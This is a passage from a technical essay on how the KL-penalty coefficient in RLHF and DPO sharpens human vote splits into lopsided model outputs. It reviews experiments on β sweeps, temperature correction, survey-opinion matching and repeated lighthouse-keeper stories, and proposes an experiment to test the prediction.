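| Typical RLHF, per Slocum and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fitted to votes; final scale varies | Yes |
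| Typical DPO, per Slocum and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.1 | Implied by the policy, in log-odds units | Yes |
| TRL's GRPO default in early 2025, per Vojnovic and Yun | 0.04 | Any, standardized within each group | Depends on the task |
| "Commonly used", per GX-Chen and colleagues | 0.001 | Not specified | Unclear |
| Output 1 or 2, GX-Chen and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 or 0 | No |
| Mathematics, Shah and colleagues | 0.05 to 1 | 1 or 0 | No |
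| GRPO comparison, Chen and colleagues | 0.05 and 0 | 1 or 0, standardized within each group | No |

The coefficient is most informative for DPO because DPO has no separate reward to rescale. A DPO coefficient of 0.1 raises the preference odds to the tenth power, to the extent that the fitted odds are accurate and training reaches the optimum.

For RLHF with a reward model, the coefficient alone doesn't determine the power, but it does make some conclusions more likely. For a β of 0.1 to match the vote from an even reference, the rewards would have to reach the policy at a tenth of their log-odds size. Standardizing them to a standard deviation of 1 would do this only if their original standard deviation was 10. At that original scale, a response one standard deviation better than another would win 99.995% of the votes, which doesn't fit the disagreement that Ouyang's team and others measured.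 The usual coefficients therefore probably amplify preferences, though how strongly is uncertain.

A developer could measure the effective coefficient by collecting many votes on a few hundred pairs and comparing the log-odds of the votes with the reward gaps the policy receives after all clipping and scaling. If the log-odds are $a$ times the gaps, the effective coefficient is $a\beta$. With a nominal β of 0.1, a 70/30 vote becomes policy odds of 69 to 1 if $a$ is 2, and 23 million to 1 if $a$ is 0.5.

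## Whether trained models behave as the formula predicts

A developer who knows the effective coefficient can work out the optimum, but training may not reach it. To measure how close training comes, an experiment has to vary β, hold everything else fixed, and record how often the model gives each answer, and few experiments do all three.

### Changing the coefficient

The formula predicts behavior best in small simulations. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a policy to choose among 100 single-token answers, starting from equal probabilities and taking 3,000 gradient steps with 32 samples each. With a uniform reference, a low β put nearly all the probability on the best-rewarded answer, while a high β spread it more widely but left more on bad answers. In another run, two answers earned the same reward, but the reference made one 15 times as likely as the other. The trained policy ended with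 the same ratio.

Their language model did worse on the easier task of outputting 1 or 2, where it stopped outputting one of the two numbers in nearly every run. The few runs that ended with only 2 most clearly contradict the formula, because its optimum favors 1 at every β, as the starting model did.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, with the KL coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The summaries of a given post became less varied as β rose, and their quality generally fell too. A stronger penalty should have made the summaries more varied by keeping the model closer to its reference, a supervised model whose summaries varied more than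 the RLHF model's.

The formula allows a higher β to reduce variety in some cases. With our 70/30 vote and a reference that recommends coffee 10% of the time, the optimal policy is most varied at β = 0.386, and raising β further moves it back toward the lopsided reference. But Kirk's reference was more varied than the trained model, so a strong enough penalty should have restored the variety. I'd guess training went wrong at the high coefficients. The code subtracted a sampled estimate of the divergence from the reward, and at β = 1 the noise in that estimate may have swamped the reward.

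Training can also miss the optimum when the coefficient is low. At the exact optimum, average reward never increases as β rises. *SuperHF* (2023) reports the final training reward for ten coefficients. It was −2.86 with no penalty, peaked at −1.85 with β = 0.2, and was −2.13 at β = 0.4. The paper attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training, so those runs did not reach the optimum.

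*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a newer sweep, with results in the expected direction. It used an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the model changes. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the smoothed measure of divergence from 0.061 to 0.887 and the model's peak quality rating from 357 to 1,122. Neither measure captures what happened to minority answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also varied the coefficient for summaries and chat, but it compared reward with divergence and did not compare the shares of different answers.

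*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) tested the related prediction that a larger entropy weight makes a policy more varied. It compared Soft Preference Learning with ordinary RLHF, and the prediction held in most cases. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Soft Preference Learning produced the least varied output of any method. The paper's tentative explanation is that giving entropy and the reference policy separate weights makes training less stable.

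Dierking and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the one we need. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value. They trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, at several KL coefficients. Because only two answers were allowed, the RLHF code could compute the reward and the divergence exactly, which removes the noise that may have spoiled Kirk's sweep. With a weaker penalty, the models favored the trained side more strongly on questions they hadn't seen, as the formula predicts.

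But their measure of dominance is too coarse to test the power 1/β. It counts the questions on which the trained side's answer is the more probable of the two, regardless of the margin. In some RLHF runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels, which imitates a 75/25 vote. If the reward model learned that split, the optimal policy from an even reference would give the trained side 75% of the answers at β = 1 and 99.998% at β = 0.1, but the measure would count both the same.

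The models also lost some of their ability to argue the other side. When a prompt told them to answer from the opposite perspective, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer, especially when the penalty was weaker. The formula is little help in predicting this, because it treats each prompt separately and the training prompts contained no such instructions.

### Undoing the sharpening with temperature

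If a low coefficient has only sharpened the vote, a user can reverse it without retraining. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each answer's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. For one-token answers, setting $T = 1/\beta$ turns the optimal policy into

$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\, e^{r(y)}.$$

With a uniform reference, sampling at temperature 1/β reproduces the vote proportions exactly. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 lowers coffee's share from 99.98% to 70%. A skewed reference changes this result only modestly. If the reference recommended coffee 90% of the time, coffee's share would be 74%.

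Early evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that an RLHF model was overconfident on multiple-choice factual questions and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. If the reference had been uniform, this would imply an effective KL coefficient of 1/2.5, or 0.4. But pretrained models already assign fairly accurate probabilities to such answers. If the reward added the same information again, the policy's log-odds would be $1 + 1/\beta$ times the correct ones, and the implied coefficient would be 0.67. The result is consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm it, because the same correction would work if something unrelated to β had sharpened the answers.

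Opinion questions are a harder test. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measured the distance between a Llama model's answers and people's. The average distance was 0.22 before any correction. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11.

If the same power had sharpened every question from an even reference, a single temperature would have brought the distance close to zero. Even the per-question temperatures left half the distance, despite the unfair advantage of being chosen using the human answers. Changing the temperature can't change which option is most likely, so it can't help when the model favors the wrong one. Fine-tuning on human answers did about as well on new questions, with a distance of 0.13.

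*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) collected 640,000 model judgments of the emotions in short texts. Every model came closer to the human distribution as the temperature rose, but open models responded two to three times as strongly as models available only through a company's API. We'd expect this if the API models started out sharper. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers an answer's probability from 88% to 79%, but from 99.98% only to 99.6%. Nobody outside the companies knows the API models' KL coefficients, so this result too is consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm it.

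The temperatures the formula calls for are often too high to use in practice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that survey answers matched the population better at higher temperatures, but used 0.9, partly to limit invalid responses. At a temperature of 10, a model would produce mostly nonsense unless the code restricted it to the listed options.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that on an ordered scale, raising the temperature also pulls the average answer toward the middle, which can make predictions less accurate. If the model had only sharpened the human distribution, the right temperature would correct both the average and the spread. When a higher temperature improves one but worsens the other, sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

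### Comparing model answers with the population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which started much of this work, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked language models questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned with human feedback, typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability, even when the public was divided. The formula could easily explain this result, but so could supervised fine-tuning on one-sided answers.

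Later studies use a similar method. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, weights respondents so that the sample represents the population, adds up the answers to each question, and compares the resulting shares with the model's probabilities.

Recent open models still give much less varied answers than people do. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave three of them a six-item questionnaire with five answer categories per item. When the models had no description of whom to imitate, their answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents and a possible maximum of 2.32. Raising the temperature never helped much. Giving the models answers from another questionnaire to imitate raised the entropy to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

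The models' narrow answers also used only the endpoints and midpoint of the five-point scale, skipping the second and fourth categories on every item. Sharpening could produce this pattern only if people favored the first, third and fifth categories on all six items, which seems unlikely. The models may instead tend to pick certain numbers on a five-point scale, whatever the question.

Models often describe the split in human preferences more accurately than their answers reproduce it. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the shares a model gives when stating in words how many people would choose each option are closer to human opinion than its own answer probabilities, which concentrate on one or two options. This is compatible with the formula, because "about 70% of people prefer coffee" is a response to a different prompt and is rewarded separately. A low coefficient can therefore stop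 a model from recommending tea while leaving it able to report that many people like tea.

The proportions a model states also have errors. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) asked models for whole distributions of survey answers and found that these differed systematically from those of human experts. Each model gave similar distributions from run to run, so random sampling couldn't explain the gap.

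None of these survey comparisons changed β. Most of them lack the model's odds before preference training, which we need to calculate what the formula predicts.

### Training stops early

Even when training moves toward the optimum, it slows down along the way. Suppose a policy recommends coffee with probability $q$, the reference does so with probability $\rho$, and the reward gap is Δ. If training follows the exact gradient and the model has one adjustable score per answer, the log-odds change at the rate

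$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(q) = 2q(1-q)\Big[\Delta - \beta\big(\mathrm{logit}(q) - \mathrm{logit}(\rho)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero at the optimum. The factor $q(1-q)$ shrinks as tea becomes rare, because a rare answer has little effect on the average reward. For the 70/30 vote with an even reference and β = 0.1, the optimum is 99.98% coffee. We calculate that reaching 99% takes about 12 times as long as reaching 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes about 235 times as long.

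A run that stops early therefore keeps more of the minority's answers than the formula predicts, and how many it keeps depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the essay version of Korbak's paper, argues that language-model training at the time changed the policy only a little. The commenter expects that developers could drop the KL term when changes are that small and rely on the training algorithm's own limit on the size of each step. Training time also mattered in Dierking's results, where the trained side became more dominant at later checkpoints of the same run.

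Early stopping can't explain why the model that should have output both 1 and 2 stopped outputting one of them, because its output distribution became narrower than the optimum.

### The network can't represent the target

The derivation of the optimum assumed the policy can be any distribution. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies what happens when it can't, using a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones. The ideal result for small β is the reference with its invalid responses removed, which keeps the odds between valid responses unchanged. He assumes the network can represent the reference but not this filtered version.

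For two policies the network *can* represent, the difference in the objective is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \big[\mu(\pi') - \mu(\pi)\big] - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the share of valid responses. As β falls, a small advantage in validity outweighs almost any loss of variety. Repeating one valid response is an easy way for a network to be valid every time, so a low coefficient pushes it in that direction.

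Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid. The policy conditions each token only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when generating the last.

| β | Result of optimizing the limited policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over about 18 sequences |
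| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% on 000 |

The filtered reference gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, and the limited policy drops all six. Other policies with the same limitation come much closer to the filtered reference, but they score lower on the objective because more of their sequences are invalid.

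Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Real language models see all the previous tokens, so their limitations are much less severe than those of the toy policy. Still, he cites proofs that standard models can't produce some filtered distributions either. The argument probably matters most for long text with strict requirements. It doesn't explain the failure on the 1-or-2 task, because the same network, when trained with MARA, output the two numbers about equally often.

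### Updates favor what the model already samples

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an explanation that fits that task better. Their theorem covers a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes, with one adjustable score per outcome. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no KL term. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then

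$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Training pushes each outcome in proportion to its probability. When two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains probability faster, and the gap between them widens.

Suppose a model gives an invalid answer half the time, and its valid answers are split 60/40 between "1" and "2". Integrating the equation shows that by the time invalid answers fall to 1%, the split has reached 83/17. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the split would still be 60/40.

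If every outcome earns the same reward, every $a_i$ is zero and the probabilities don't change. With a KL penalty, the objective's only optimum has the reference odds, so exact training should eventually undo the drift toward collapse, much as GX-Chen's simulation settled on the reference's 15-to-1 ratio. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty merely opposes it is therefore too strong.

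Real training may never get that far, because the model learns only from sampled answers. If tea's share has fallen to 0.1% and each step uses 128 samples, 88% of steps contain no tea. With a small β, the pull back toward the reference is also weak. Random drift in the early samples would explain why some of the 1-or-2 runs ended on the number that the reference disfavored.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, this method found all four, while GRPO settled on one despite an entropy bonus. However, the method makes the target probabilities proportional to the reward rather than its exponential, so with rewards of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea, the policy would always recommend coffee. To match the vote, a developer would have to use $e^r$ as the reward.

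Other details of training affect variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reusing each batch of samples for more updates lowered the model's entropy and the variety of its responses. Models that diverge from the reference by similar amounts can also differ in variety. In *ReCo* (2026), a reweighted version of GRPO finished with an entropy of 0.164, compared with 0.041 for the ordinary version, although their divergences were similar.

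Narrowing can also spread between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on mathematics questions the model had never solved. Wrong answers all earn the same reward, so the formula predicts that their proportions relative to each other will stay the same. But the network uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns on one carries over to the rest.

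### Elias in the lighthouse

Preference training may also narrow a model's output through the examples it contains, whatever the coefficient. The most detailed evidence comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which collected a total of 20,000 stories from four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words, including Elias, Elara, keeper and lighthouse, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51%.

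They then looked for the words in the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute has made public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

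At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the post-training stories from the supervised stage, 8.0% from the DPO stage and 10.9% from the reinforcement-learning stage. The models' habit clearly didn't come from imitating ordinary fiction, and these percentages are far too low for simple copying of the post-training data to explain it.

The odds rule could account for the missing amplification. Suppose the reference model wrote such stories 3% of the time, the rate in the supervised data. An increase from 3% to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 240. At β = 0.1, that requires a reward gap of only 0.55, which corresponds to a 63/37 preference split.

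But nobody has measured the two numbers this calculation needs, the reference model's rate of lighthouse stories and the reward gap. The rate for the bare request "write a story" could be well above 3%, since many stories in the supervised data answer requests for fan fiction about particular characters. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether raters favored lighthouses. If the rejected stories contained lighthouses just as often, the reward gap might be zero.

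Hamilton and Mimno suspect a different mechanism. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and training may teach models to avoid both. The probability removed from those stories must shift to others, and a story about a lighthouse keeper is a safe choice. This could happen at any β that lets the model learn the restriction.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) discusses this work alongside Zhang and colleagues' explanation that annotators prefer familiar text. Names like Elara were rare in earlier text, which is some evidence against that explanation, though a name can be rare overall and still be likely after a request for a story. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training affect variety in different ways, so comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't separate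 their effects.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tested 20 models with a procedure that checks each proposed name and rejects overused ones. The procedure reduced name concentration by 95% without retraining, but the plots still converged.

### An experiment that would decide

Only the first five rows below come from experiments that changed the coefficient, and only the first two of those measured how often each answer appeared.

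| Evidence | Changed β? | Measured answer shares? | Fit with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues, 100-token simulations | Yes | Yes | Good |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, output 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Kirk and colleagues, summaries | Yes | No, variety | Opposite direction |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Yes | No, quality and divergence | Right direction |
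| Dierking and colleagues | Yes | No, which side leads | Right direction |
| Temperature and survey studies | No | Yes | Partial |
| Hamilton and Mimno, stories | No | Word frequencies | Possible, with unmeasured inputs |

A better experiment could start from Dierking's design. The researchers would choose a few hundred questions with two reasonable one-token answers and collect about 400 votes on each, enough to estimate a 70/30 split to within about 5 points. They would use the log-odds of the vote as the reward, with no clipping or standardization, so the nominal and effective coefficients are the same. In a second set of runs, they could use a fitted reward model after checking its predictions against the votes.

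Next, researchers would fine-tune several reference models to give one answer different probabilities, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and measure the resulting odds directly. They would train from each reference model at β = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, with several random seeds, and save checkpoints until the answer probabilities stop changing. They would read these probabilities from the model instead of counting samples, because a thousand samples are too few to distinguish 99.98% from 100%.

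For each coefficient, they could then fit

$$\mathrm{logit}(q) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(\rho) + b\,\mathrm{logit}(p),$$

where $p$ is the vote's share for an answer, $\rho$ the reference's and $q$ the trained model's. The formula predicts $a = 1$ and $b = 1/\beta$. If training stops too early, $b$ will be smaller than $1/\beta$ and still rising at the last checkpoint. If updates favor whatever the model already samples, $a$ will exceed 1 and different seeds will give different answers. Limited expressiveness should hardly matter for one-token answers, so it would show up only when the researchers repeat the experiment with free text and classify the opinions in it.

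The most informative test is one where most people prefer the answer that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, but the reference model recommends coffee only 10% of the time and tea otherwise. The trained model should then recommend tea more often when β is above 0.386 and coffee more often when β is below it. The votes, the reference model and the training examples are the same in every run, so a switch near that value would be hard to attribute to anything but β.
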